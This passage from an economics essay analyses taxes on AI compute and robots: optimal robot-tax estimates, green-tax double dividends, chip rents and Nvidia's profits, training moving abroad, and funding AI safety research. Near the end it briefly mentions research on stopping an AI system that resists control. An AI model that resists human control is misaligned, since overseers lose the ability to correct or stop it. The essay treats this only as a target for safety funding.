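In this model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost income tax fails. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because most of this research assumes that governments will have enough revenue for essential services, as *Automation and Taxation* (2021) notes.

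Costinot and Werning based their estimates on how wages changed in parts of the United States where companies installed more robots between 1990 and 2007. Their 2019 draft put the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. A later draft (Costinot and Werning, 2022) gave a range of 3.78 to 6.42 percent, with a main estimate of 4.28 percent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reported the 1 to 3.7 percent range when Costinot and Werning's article appeared in a journal. He quoted Werning saying people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

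Even these rates may be too high for computing. In the 2022 draft, total wages were 245 times what companies spent on robots, so even a slight effect on wages was large compared with the cost of the robots. Wages are only about 27 times the earlier estimate of $370 billion for AI hardware in the United States. If a 1 percent increase in AI hardware affected wages as much as a 1 percent increase in robots did, the same formula would reduce the 4.28 percent tax to about 0.5 percent. AI would have to affect wages about 20 times as much as robots did to justify a 10 percent tax on these grounds.

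Costinot and Werning also found, in a simplified economy, that the best tax on machines falls as machines improve. Inequality grows, but each additional machine adds less to it, so taxing machines reduces inequality less.

Robots may also affect different low earners in different ways. Routine workers tend to earn more than cleaners and carers but less than managers and engineers. A robot tax that raises routine workers' pay therefore narrows their pay gap with engineers but widens the one with cleaners. A 2018 draft of Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* estimated the best tax at 1.8 percent if people can't change occupation and 0.86 percent if they can. The gain was worth about $21 per person a year in the first case and $9 in the second.

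The published version, Thuemmel (2023), instead found that governments should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they become cheaper. But it found that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing, because changing the income tax achieves most of the possible gain.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) give a reason for taxing automation that does not depend on reducing inequality. Displaced workers usually earn less for a while and then recover part of the loss in a new job. If they could borrow, they could spread the loss over many years. A worker who can't borrow might give up $130 five years from now to have $100 today, but a company deciding when to automate ignores how badly she needs the money.

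Their best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to about zero by year 25. It slows automation, so the first half takes 22 years instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Giving displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker. At that price, the $7.5 billion left from the training tax would cover 375,000 people.

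The robot taxes in these models are small mainly because other policies can achieve most of the same goals. An income tax can help low earners directly, whereas a robot tax helps them only by making companies produce at a higher cost. The robot taxes are often temporary because workers eventually retire or find other jobs. A tax on profits would not raise production costs, but it would not slow automation either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a company that keeps the same share of every dollar of profit automates as much as it would without the tax.

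It isn't clear whether AI should be taxed or subsidised. Robots mainly replaced routine workers, but AI may replace programmers and analysts, who earn more than most people. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI lowers the pay of office and professional workers relative to manual workers. It concludes that the government should subsidise AI while professionals are still better off, because AI narrows the gap between the two groups. The government should start taxing AI when professionals begin to think they would be better off in manual jobs, for example when a programmer considers becoming an electrician. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka think this could happen soon, but they do not estimate a date or a tax rate.

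### When people cannot find work

Unions, minimum wages and the cost of hiring can keep pay too high for everyone who wants a job to find one. A new job then does more good than it would if jobs were easy to find. Suppose a job costs an employer $50,000 a year and pays $30,000 after tax. Someone who could already get such a job but was undecided about taking it gives up free time worth about $30,000, so society gains about $20,000. Someone who has looked for work for months might give up time worth only $10,000, so society would gain $40,000.

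A payroll tax cut creates such jobs only if it lowers what employers pay. If the tax on this job falls by $500 and take-home pay stays at $30,000, the job costs $49,500 and employers have a reason to hire more people. If workers instead bargain their take-home pay up by $500, the job still costs $50,000 and the tax cut creates no jobs.

Somebody other than workers also has to bear the new tax. *Environmental taxation and employment* (Bovenberg, 1995) sets out two conditions for a green tax reform to increase employment by lowering the tax burden on work. The reform must not add much to the total burden on the private sector, and it must shift some of the burden from workers to owners of capital, owners of natural resources or people who live on benefits.

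Bovenberg thought the first condition was hard to meet because companies have to pay for cleaner production as well as the tax. The $500 million direct cost in the training example is the same kind of burden. He concluded that governments should judge environmental taxes by what they do for the environment and use other policies to create jobs.

In some later models, the swap does create jobs. Koskela, Schöb and Sinn, in *Green Tax Reform and Competitiveness*, assumed that workers' take-home pay is fixed. Moving taxes from labour to energy then leads companies to hire more people and use less energy. Employment and welfare rise as long as the tax on energy stays below the tax on labour.

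In the previous section, an insurer could settle a claim with $10 of computing or pay $11 for a clerk's work. Suppose the clerk is unemployed and her time is worth only $3 to her. If a compute tax gets her hired, the gain is $7, the $10 of computing saved minus the $3 value of her time. The gain was only $1.80 when her time was worth the $8.20 she took home.

Bovenberg and van der Ploeg also held take-home pay fixed in *Consequences of Environmental Tax Reform for Unemployment and Welfare* (1998). Employment rises in their model if companies can easily replace natural resources with workers, if a large share of income goes to something in fixed supply, such as land, and if taxes on resources and profits start low. Landowners bear part of the new tax because they can't move their land.

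Some models let pay vary. In *Tax Reform, Structural Unemployment and the Environment*, also from 1998, Bovenberg and van der Ploeg assumed that costly hiring causes unemployment. Employment could rise if the swap moved the tax burden from workers to people without regular jobs. *Environmental Tax Reform in a Small Open Economy with Structural Unemployment* examined a unionised economy in which an energy tax moves jobs from industries that compete internationally to those that serve the home market. Total employment rises if wages are higher in the internationally competing industries.

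Shifting the tax burden to people without jobs hurts those who have lost their jobs to AI, whom many supporters of compute taxes most want to help. Suppose a compute tax raises everyone's living costs by $100 a year and a payroll tax cut gives each worker $100. Workers break even, but an unemployed person is $100 worse off. Because unemployment is now harder to live with, workers may accept lower pay, and employers may hire more of them. If the government raises benefits to match prices, it protects the unemployed but removes this source of new jobs.

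In the training example, the payroll tax cut would add few jobs. The $7.5 billion cut is 0.075 percent of wages. If employers kept all of it and hired 0.5 percent more people for each 1 percent fall in labour costs, they would add about 60,000 jobs in an economy with roughly 160 million. If workers captured three-quarters of the cut through higher pay, employers would add only 15,000. Neither figure subtracts the jobs lost to the compute tax.

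These models suit Europe in the 1990s better than the United States today. Unemployment in the European Union was nearly 11 percent in 1997, and unions set much of the pay there. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in July 2026, so a payroll tax cut would probably do less to bring unemployed people into work and more to raise pay.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest sign that AI replaces workers appears among people starting their careers. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work, according to GeekWire. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. The researchers did not find widespread job losses across the economy.

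In the original study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the decline was mostly in occupations where AI tends to do tasks by itself. Employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew. This suggests AI replaces some beginners and may help their senior colleagues.

The 19 percent gap is a difference between groups, so it does not mean AI has eliminated 19 percent of these jobs. Some of the young people may have found other work, and technology companies that overhired during the pandemic would have cut back anyway. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on average pay or hours in exposed Danish occupations, although the chatbots it studied were much less capable than today's.

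Growiec and colleagues cite research on European regions suggesting that AI reduces wage inequality while shifting income from workers to owners of capital. But workers can earn more even if their share of income falls, and the interaction effect depends on how much they earn.

The evidence so far gives only weak support for the idea that taxing AI's use would raise total wages. Suppose the young workers in the Stanford comparison earn 1 percent of all wages, or $100 billion, and AI caused the whole gap. If a 10 percent tax on AI hardware closed a tenth of the gap, these workers would earn about $2.3 billion more. The tax would raise up to $37 billion. If other workers bore even a tenth of that, they would lose $3.7 billion, and total wages would fall. The interaction effect would still be a loss, though a much smaller one than if workers bore the whole tax.

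The evidence is less useful for judging a training tax, because the tax's effect on wages depends on models that developers have not trained yet. If those models would replace experienced workers as well as beginners, delaying the models could raise wages for a time.

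## Who bears the tax: scarce chips, market power and computing that moves abroad

In most of the examples so far, workers bear the whole compute tax. If chipmakers and investors can't move their business elsewhere, they bear some of it, and the interaction loss is smaller.

### When nobody can make more chips

Suppose chipmakers can produce only 1 million AI chips this year. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, and buyers want exactly 1 million of them at a price of $40,000. The $30,000 difference is economic rent, a return above what chipmakers need to supply the chips.

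The government now charges buyers $4,000 per chip. If sellers kept their price at $40,000, some buyers would drop out, and sellers would be left with chips they could still sell at a large profit at a lower price. So they cut the price to $36,000. Buyers still pay $40,000 in total, so AI services cost the same and wages don't change.

The tax raises $4 billion. With M at 1.154, using the money to cut the payroll tax gains $616 million, and there is no interaction loss to subtract. This is a second dividend in the strong sense. But there is no first dividend, because developers use as many chips as before.

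Most cases lie in between. Let s be the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 percent, and d the percentage by which purchases fall. Buyers then bear a share s/(s + d) of a small tax. If s and d are both 1, buyers bear half, and the swap gains 7.7 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 15.4. If s is 9 and d is still 1, buyers bear 90 percent and the gain shrinks to 1.5 cents.

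A tax on training alone would capture little of these rents. Cloud companies could move chips from training to answering customers' questions, so the supply of chips for training is flexible even when the total supply is fixed. A training tax is therefore more likely than a general chip tax to reduce harm and less likely to produce a second dividend.

### Carbon taxes and scarce fuel

Bento and Jacobsen (2007), in *Ricardian rents, environmental policy and the 'double-dividend' hypothesis*, added a fixed factor of this kind to the standard analysis of pollution taxes. In their model, companies make the polluting good from labour and a natural resource in fixed supply, such as coal. To roughly match American electricity, they assumed that the resource accounts for a quarter of production costs and that labour is taxed at 40 percent.

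Consumers bear about 85 percent of the pollution tax in this model, and owners of the resource bear the other 15 percent. Even that small share is enough to make people better off, before counting any environmental benefit, if the government uses the revenue to cut the labour tax. This holds as long as the pollution tax reduces emissions by no more than about 11 percent. Besides shrinking the interaction loss, the pollution tax makes the owners poorer, so they work a little more.

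The table shows the cost of the swap on a scale where 100 is the cost of the same cut in emissions in an economy with no other taxes and no fixed factor. A negative figure is a gain.

| | Emissions fall by 10% | By 25% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | −17 | 103 | 137 |
| Resource is 12.5% of costs | 66 | 118 | 133 |
| Resource is 50% of costs | −289 | 62 | 154 |
| Government already taxes rents at 40%, not 10% | 45 | 124 | 145 |

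With no fixed factor, a 10 percent cut in emissions costs about 133, similar to the results of earlier studies. The gain disappears for larger cuts because the tax has used up the available rent, and the gain is much smaller if the government already taxes rents heavily.

Bento and Jacobsen point out that the two dividends conflict. The part of the tax that falls on resource owners doesn't raise the price of the harmful good, so it doesn't discourage people from buying it. A government therefore has to set a higher tax to achieve a given cut in pollution.

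The result does not hold everywhere. Fraser and Waschik built similar models of Australia and Britain. In Australia, the fixed factor made the double dividend significantly larger when the government cut consumption taxes, but there was no double dividend when it cut income tax. In Britain, they found little evidence of one from either tax cut. The income tax result is more worrying for compute taxes, because a payroll tax cut is closer to an income tax cut than to a consumption tax cut.

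### Is Nvidia's profit a rent?

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. Before tax and investment income, its profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar.

If chips account for half the cost of an hour of computing, Nvidia's profit would be about a third of that cost. In Bento and Jacobsen's model, a tax swap that cuts emissions by 10 percent produces a gain once the fixed factor exceeds 22 percent of costs. On this rough comparison, computing exceeds that threshold, provided that the profit is rent.

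Some of a chipmaker's profit may be the reward for past risk. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion developing a chip, and only one succeeds, earning $120 billion. The winner made $110 billion on a $10 billion investment, but the ten together made only $20 billion on the $100 billion they spent. A 25 percent tax on the winner's profit would take $27.5 billion and leave the group with a loss of $7.5 billion. Companies that expected such a tax might not develop the next chip. Korinek and Lockwood warn of this problem and note that a tax on rents should treat gains and losses alike. If the government also refunded 25 percent of the losers' costs, it would collect $5 billion overall and the group would keep $15 billion.

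Past risk is unlikely to explain all of Nvidia's profit. The company's operating expenses, which include its current research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter. Its operating income that quarter would cover about two years of those expenses at the same rate. Still, nobody knows how much of the profit a government could take before Nvidia and its rivals invested less.

### How long the scarcity will last

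Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028 (mostly calendar 2027), and its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). One supplier, Kinsus, plans to increase its capacity to make chip packaging material for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the additional capacity to be ready in the third quarter of 2028.

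Rapid growth alone does not mean a tax would reduce supply. If the factories already under construction determine how many chips Nvidia can sell in 2027, a tax that year would fall mainly on rents. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Those commitments give it a strong reason to keep selling even at a lower price. By 2029, though, suppliers would have had time to build less, and customers would bear more of the tax.

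Nvidia's response to its own rising costs is an ambiguous hint about who would bear a tax. It is revising its prices for fiscal 2028, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent next quarter. The margin could fall whether Nvidia absorbs the higher costs or customers pay the whole increase. For example, if the cost of making a $40,000 chip rose from $10,000 to $12,000 and Nvidia raised the price to $42,000, its margin would still fall from 75 percent to 71.4 percent.

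### Taxing the profit instead

A tax on profits would capture chip rents more accurately than a tax on chips. A tax of $4,000 per chip takes the same amount from a company that earns $30,000 in profit on each chip as from a rival that earns $3,000. The rival would have to raise its price or stop selling, and the dominant company would face less competition. A 20 percent tax on those profits would take $6,000 from the first company and $600 from the second.

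Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on computing from taxes on the companies that produce it, and consider taxes on the companies efficient if they earn monopoly rents. These rents are hard to identify. A company can report profits in a low-tax country, and an ordinary corporate tax falls on the returns that investors need as well as on rents.

However, a profits tax would not make developers train less. Faivre and Cen see it as a way to collect money from the companies that gain most from very large models, but point out that it doesn't put a price on any particular harm. A government that wants both dividends could tax chipmakers' profits to fund a payroll tax cut and separately tax the largest training runs to reduce harm. Little of the money for the payroll tax cut would then come from the training tax.

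### When a dominant seller holds back supply

In the first example, factories could make only a million chips. Suppose instead that one company dominates the market and could make more, but sells only a million because selling more would require a lower price and reduce its profit. Some customers who would pay $35,000 for a chip that costs $10,000 to make then go without one.

A tax makes this worse. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a $4,000 tax leads the company to raise the total price to buyers by $2,000, to $42,000, and absorb the other $2,000. It sells about 67,000 fewer chips. Each would have been worth about $41,000 to a buyer and cost $10,000 to make, so society loses about $2.1 billion to raise $3.7 billion. The loss is 55 cents per dollar raised, far more than the 15.4 cents gained by cutting the payroll tax.

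The loss would be only about 8 cents per dollar if the chips cost $40,000 to make and competing companies sold them at that price, because the first chips given up would be worth hardly more than their cost. Monopoly pricing acts here as an existing distortion alongside labour taxes, which is how *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions* treats it.

The high price already discourages computing, as a corrective tax would. If a chip did $5,000 of harm over its life, a price $30,000 above cost would deter computing more than the harm justified, and a further tax would do more damage than good.

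The effect of a compute tax therefore depends on why chips are expensive. If factories can't meet demand, a modest tax takes some of the scarcity rent and leaves output unchanged. If the seller is limiting supply to keep prices high, the same tax reduces output that was already too low. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year and it is paying suppliers to expand, which suggests that capacity is the tighter limit for now. Market power may become the more important limit as new factories open.

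### Rents that belong to foreigners

A government that counts only its own citizens' welfare has another reason to tax rents. Suppose an American chip tax raises $10 billion, entirely from rents, and a quarter of those rents belong to foreigners who own shares in Nvidia or in suppliers such as TSMC in Taiwan. Americans lose $7.5 billion and receive a $10 billion payroll tax cut, so they gain $2.5 billion on top of the $1.5 billion recycling gain. The $2.5 billion is a transfer from foreign owners, so it is not a gain for the world as a whole.

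A single country cannot easily shift the tax onto chip owners, because they can sell elsewhere. If the world's supply is fixed and buyers everywhere respond equally to price, a small tax lowers the world price by the tax multiplied by the taxing country's share of purchases. If Americans buy 60 percent of AI chips, a 10 percent American tax lowers the world price by about 6 percent, so American buyers pay about 4 percent more. If Britain buys 3 percent and imposes the same tax, its buyers bear nearly all of it.

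Foreign buyers pay 6 percent less. If a 1 percent change in price changes purchases by 1 percent, American purchases fall by 4 percent and foreign purchases rise by 6 percent. The tax therefore moves some computing abroad but leaves the total unchanged.

Other governments could also retaliate. If they taxed American cloud services and took $2.5 billion from American owners, the national gain would disappear, and both sides would lose the trade that the two taxes prevented. The threat of retaliation alone can stop a tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped a 3 percent tax on large companies' digital revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

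### Training that moves abroad

Developers can respond to a training tax by training less or training elsewhere. In the example below, the tax is again 10 percent on $100 billion of training, M is 1.154, the whole cost reaches prices or wages, and each $3 chip hour causes $1 of harm.

A 1 percent rise in cost reduces training in the country by 0.5 percent in the first case, where none of it moves abroad, and by 3 percent in the second. Of the $30 billion that leaves the tax base in the second case, $27 billion moves abroad and $3 billion is no longer spent on training anywhere. Less training stops than in the first case because developers that move no longer face the tax.

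| | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training that stops | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Training that moves abroad | $0 | $27 billion |
| Revenue | $9.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Revenue-recycling gain | $1.46 billion | $1.08 billion |
| Tax-interaction loss | −$1.50 billion | −$1.31 billion |
| Direct cost | −$0.25 billion | −$1.50 billion |
| Second dividend | −$0.29 billion | −$1.73 billion |
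| Harm prevented | $1.67 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Total | +$1.38 billion | −$0.73 billion |

Relocation shrinks both dividends because the government has less money for the payroll tax cut and the tax stops less training. The direct cost grows because foreign sites are more expensive or less convenient; otherwise developers would already have used them. A tax of 5 percent instead of 10 would roughly break even in the second case.

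The result could be worse if the host country has weaker safety rules, since each hour of training might then do more harm. It could be better if the harm is local, as when a state taxes data centres because they strain its power grid. That state benefits when they leave, although they may strain the grid in their new location.

### How readily data centres move

Evidence from within the United States suggests data centres respond strongly to taxes. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by data centres receiving the state's sales tax exemption would not have happened there without it. The exemption is worth about 6 percent of the price of equipment, so their estimate implies an elasticity of around 15.

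That seems too high to apply elsewhere. In a 2018 research review, the economist Timothy Bartik concluded that typical incentives change the location decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. Data centres may be easier to attract than most businesses because they employ few people and can serve distant customers. Virginia's new electricity tax is too recent and too small to provide a clear answer soon.

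Moving to another country is harder than moving to another state. A developer needs a large supply of power, permission to import the chips and confidence that nobody will steal its model. American export controls rule out some places, and Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre chips to China in its latest forecast. Developers also can't easily move a data centre they have already built. The elasticity is therefore probably low in the first year of a tax and higher after several years, when developers have chosen sites for new data centres. Training is more mobile than answering customers' questions, because no customer is waiting for a reply.

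### Border charges, taxes on users and international agreement

A border charge would tax imported AI services for training done abroad. The European Union similarly charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement, but a model is harder to assess than a shipment of steel. Suppose a developer trains a model abroad for $1 billion and makes 40 percent of its sales in the United States. A 10 percent tax would have cost it $100 million if it had trained the model in the United States. If the border charge covers only the American share of sales, the developer pays $40 million and still saves $60 million by training abroad. If the charge covers all of the training, a second country with the same policy would tax that training again.

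Officials would also have to verify how much computing a foreign data centre had used months earlier. A model that a developer uses only inside its own foreign laboratory would never cross the border, however dangerous it was.

Taxing AI services where the customers are avoids much of the problem of computing moving abroad, because customers are less likely to move than data centres. Faivre and Cen consider this a reason to tax consumption, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest using existing value-added taxes, with exemptions for businesses. Such a tax would raise money without driving training abroad, but it would not make training more expensive, and neither would any other token tax.

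A government could instead tax a developer's worldwide training in proportion to its share of sales in the country. American states already divide companies' profits in much this way. At a 10 percent rate, a developer with $10 billion of training and 40 percent of its sales in the United States would owe tax on $4 billion, or $400 million, wherever it trained. Training less would still lower its bill, but by only 4 cents per dollar instead of 10. The government would need reliable records from other countries, and those countries might object as the United States did to Canada's tax.

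An international agreement would work better than any of these if enough countries joined. If every plausible location charged the same rate, companies would save no tax by moving. A general chip tax would also fall more heavily on rents, because chip owners would have no untaxed buyers. But each country would have a reason to stay out, because it could attract billions of dollars of training while bearing only part of the added risk. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a 15 percent minimum tax on large companies' profits, but the United States later negotiated a broad exemption for its own multinationals.

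An agreement to tax chips might need fewer members because only a few places make the most advanced ones. Taiwan could collect the tax at TSMC's factories, and it would apply wherever the chips ended up. China could still train models on chips it made itself. Taiwan would also hold the revenue, so Congress could use it to cut American payroll taxes only if the agreement gave the United States a share.

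## Spending the revenue on safety research

A government could spend the revenue from a compute tax on AI safety research instead of cutting the payroll tax. Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax GPUs for this purpose, but leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on whether the research is worth the money and partly on whether a tax on computing should pay for it. People can easily confuse these two questions, but the research could be worth funding even if a compute tax is the wrong way to fund it.

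### What a dollar of research has to be worth

Spending the revenue on safety research does not reduce distorting taxes, so it cannot yield a second dividend in the strict sense. The same revenue could fund a payroll tax cut, so each dollar spent on research should be worth more than M, the value of a dollar off the payroll tax. M is about $1.15 in the earlier examples, or $1 if the government has already chosen the best taxes for redistributing income.

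In the earlier example, a 10 percent tax on training raised $9 billion. Research costing that much would have to be worth at least $10.4 billion. If we value each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, the research would meet that threshold by reducing the chance of human extinction by about three in a million. If M were 1, the required reduction would be about 2.6 in a million. Nobody can predict the effect of research that precisely, so the choice of M matters much less here than a judgement about how good the research is.

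### Why a compute tax should pay for it

Safety research does the same good whichever tax pays for it. To see what a compute tax adds, suppose the government makes the change in two steps. First, it introduces the training tax and uses the $9 billion in revenue to cut the payroll tax. Together, these changes cost people about $600 million before counting any reduction in harm. Then it reverses the payroll tax cut and spends the $9 billion on research. If the research is worth $15 billion, this second step gains $4.6 billion.

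The whole package gains $4 billion, but the government could have gained $4.6 billion by skipping the training tax and paying for the research with a higher payroll tax. The training tax improves the package only if the tax itself prevents at least $600 million of harm.

There may be a political reason to link the tax to research spending. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A tax bill could also set up a research fund. If the alternative is no research at all, it is fair to compare the package with doing nothing.

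Some people would also say, reasonably, that it is fair for companies creating a risk to pay to reduce it. But the company that pays the tax may not bear its cost. If developers pass the whole tax on through higher prices or lower wages, workers pay for the research much as they would under a payroll tax.

The tax and the research can also make each other more useful. Suppose a new AI system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if its developer released it today. The release is 18 months away, and safety research removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each month. A tax that delays the release by 18 days then lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points. If more funding doubles the pace of research to 4 percent a month, the same delay lowers the risk by 0.12 points. At 20 percent a month, the delay lowers the risk by only 0.02 points, because research would already have removed nearly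 all of it. This supports having both policies, though the money for the research could come from elsewhere.

More directly, a training tax makes safety research more expensive because the research uses the same chips. In Gan's racing model, companies give safety research a tenth as much computing as capability research. If they divided $100 billion this way, safety research would get about $9 billion, and a tax that reduced all computing by 10 percent would cut that by about $900 million. The government could replace the lost research with a tenth of the revenue. This would remove one way a compute tax could make AI more dangerous and leave about $8 billion for cutting the payroll tax.

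### Jones's estimate of the right budget

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. His main case makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, at the end of a ten-year period.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
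- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million today, and future generations count for nothing.

If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, the remaining risk is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here δ₀ is the original risk, φ (phi) is the share that spending can remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of the removable part that a year's GDP would eliminate. (Both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Jones then finds the share of GDP at which the last dollar spent is worth as much as a dollar of consumption:

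| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The original risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The original risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent of them, typically because the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

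These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. GDP is about $85,000 per American, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. This would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count only one year of spending against the value of a life, although the spending lasts ten years.

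Counting all ten years changes the answer. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is worth $50,000 per person. Under the formula, spending initially removes that half at a rate of 0.69 per year's GDP, so the first dollar is worth 0.69 × $50,000 / $85,000, or about 41 cents. That is well below $1.15, and most of his simulations would probably favour spending nothing on this accounting.

Spending on research is still easy to justify under somewhat different assumptions. The first dollar passes the test if the original risk is above about 3 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Counting one future generation, which triples the value at stake in his model, raises the first dollar's worth to about $1.22, just enough to pass.

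The assumption about how effective the research would be matters most and has the least evidence. The main case implies that $9 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction by about one in a million, a third of what the test requires, and that the first billion dollars would do hardly more good than the hundredth billion. If funders choose the best projects first, a small budget could be far more effective. Research that cost $9 billion and lowered the risk by one in 100,000 would be worth $34 billion, so a few billion dollars may be well spent even if Jones's trillions would not be.

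### What governments and donors spend now

The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. By comparison, Jones thought it easy to justify spending one percent of American GDP, which would be about $300 billion.

Private funding has grown quickly since then. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of grant-makers. The total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, a pace of about $350 million a year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. Some large funders do not publish all their AI grants, so any total is partly a guess.

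*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national programmes. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, has reported funding of £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 to set up an American counterpart.

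Governments and donors together may be spending around $1 billion on safety research in 2026. Developers' own spending could be larger, but they do not publish comparable figures. Each 1 percent of the estimated $100 billion that leading developers spend on training compute would add another $1 billion.

Once lost receipts from other taxes are subtracted, a 10 percent training tax would raise about $7.5 billion, more than seven times what governments and donors may be spending on safety research. A tax of about 1.3 percent would be enough to double their spending. A government that wants only to fund research therefore needs a much lower tax than one that wants developers to train less.

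### How much extra research the money would buy

Developers probably do too little safety research because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a project costs a developer $10 million and is worth $6 million to it and $9 million to everyone else. The developer won't pay for the project alone, but a grant of a little over $4 million would make it worthwhile for the developer. Publishing the results helps rivals make their systems safer, which adds to the public benefit but may reduce the developer's advantage.

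A grant can also pay for work that a developer would have done anyway. If a is the share of each public dollar that becomes extra research, and the developer's owners keep the rest, each dollar of extra research has to be worth more than

1 + (M − 1)/a

With M at 1.154, the threshold is $1.15 if all the money becomes extra research, $1.26 if 60 percent does and $1.77 if 20 percent does. It rises because the government pays the cost of raising the whole dollar, including the part that only replaces private money. The formula counts a dollar kept by the owners as a full dollar of benefit, so the threshold would be higher for anyone who gives those owners less weight. It would be higher still if the developer used the money it saved to train more dangerous models.

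Extra money may also raise researchers' pay more than their number. Suppose total spending rose from $1 billion to $8.5 billion and all of it went to salaries. If a 1 percent rise in pay attracted 0.5 percent more researchers, their number would about double and their pay would about quadruple. If it attracted 2 percent more, their number would about quadruple and their pay would about double. The number of researchers should respond more to pay over ten years than over one, since universities would have time to train more people. Safety research also needs computing, which the government can buy more quickly than it can add researchers.

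Some safety research also makes models more capable. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make them follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful to customers. If a dollar of such research prevents $2 of harm but adds $1 of harm by speeding up dangerous models, its net value is only $1, which is less than M. Developers already have a commercial reason to do this work, so public money for it is more likely to replace their own. A research fund should favour work that makes AI safer without making it easier to sell, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and finding ways to stop a system that resists control.

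### Clean energy and the need for two policies

Climate economists have studied a similar choice between taxing pollution and subsidising research into cleaner technology. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. Scientists in the model improve whichever technology is more profitable, which at first is the dirty one because it is more advanced and has a larger market. Each discovery also helps later scientists, who do not pay for it.

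The economy therefore has two problems: companies ignore the harm from pollution, and scientists ignore the benefit of their work to later scientists. The best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. If the government can use only the tax, it has to set the rate high enough to redirect scientists as well as reduce pollution. In one case, the tax has to start 40 times higher than it would alongside a subsidy. Across the four reported cases, the loss from relying on the tax alone is equivalent to 1 to 3.2 percent of consumption.

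A subsidy without a tax can be even more wasteful. Fischer and Newell (2008), in *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation*, simulated several ways of cutting carbon dioxide emissions from American power stations by 4.8 percent. A charge of $7 a ton cost about $240 million a year, excluding the climate benefit. A subsidy for renewable energy research had to cover 88 percent of research costs to achieve the same cut, and it cost about 12.5 times as much as the charge. Power companies kept burning coal while they waited for the research to make renewable energy cheaper.

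Combining the policies worked best. Fischer and Newell assumed that companies capture only half the value of their research, which justified a 50 percent research subsidy. With that subsidy and a small one for producing renewable energy, a charge of $4.50 a ton was enough, and the package produced a slight gain of $40 million a year. The charge still accounted for most of the emissions cut, since the research subsidy alone would have reduced emissions by only 1.4 percent.

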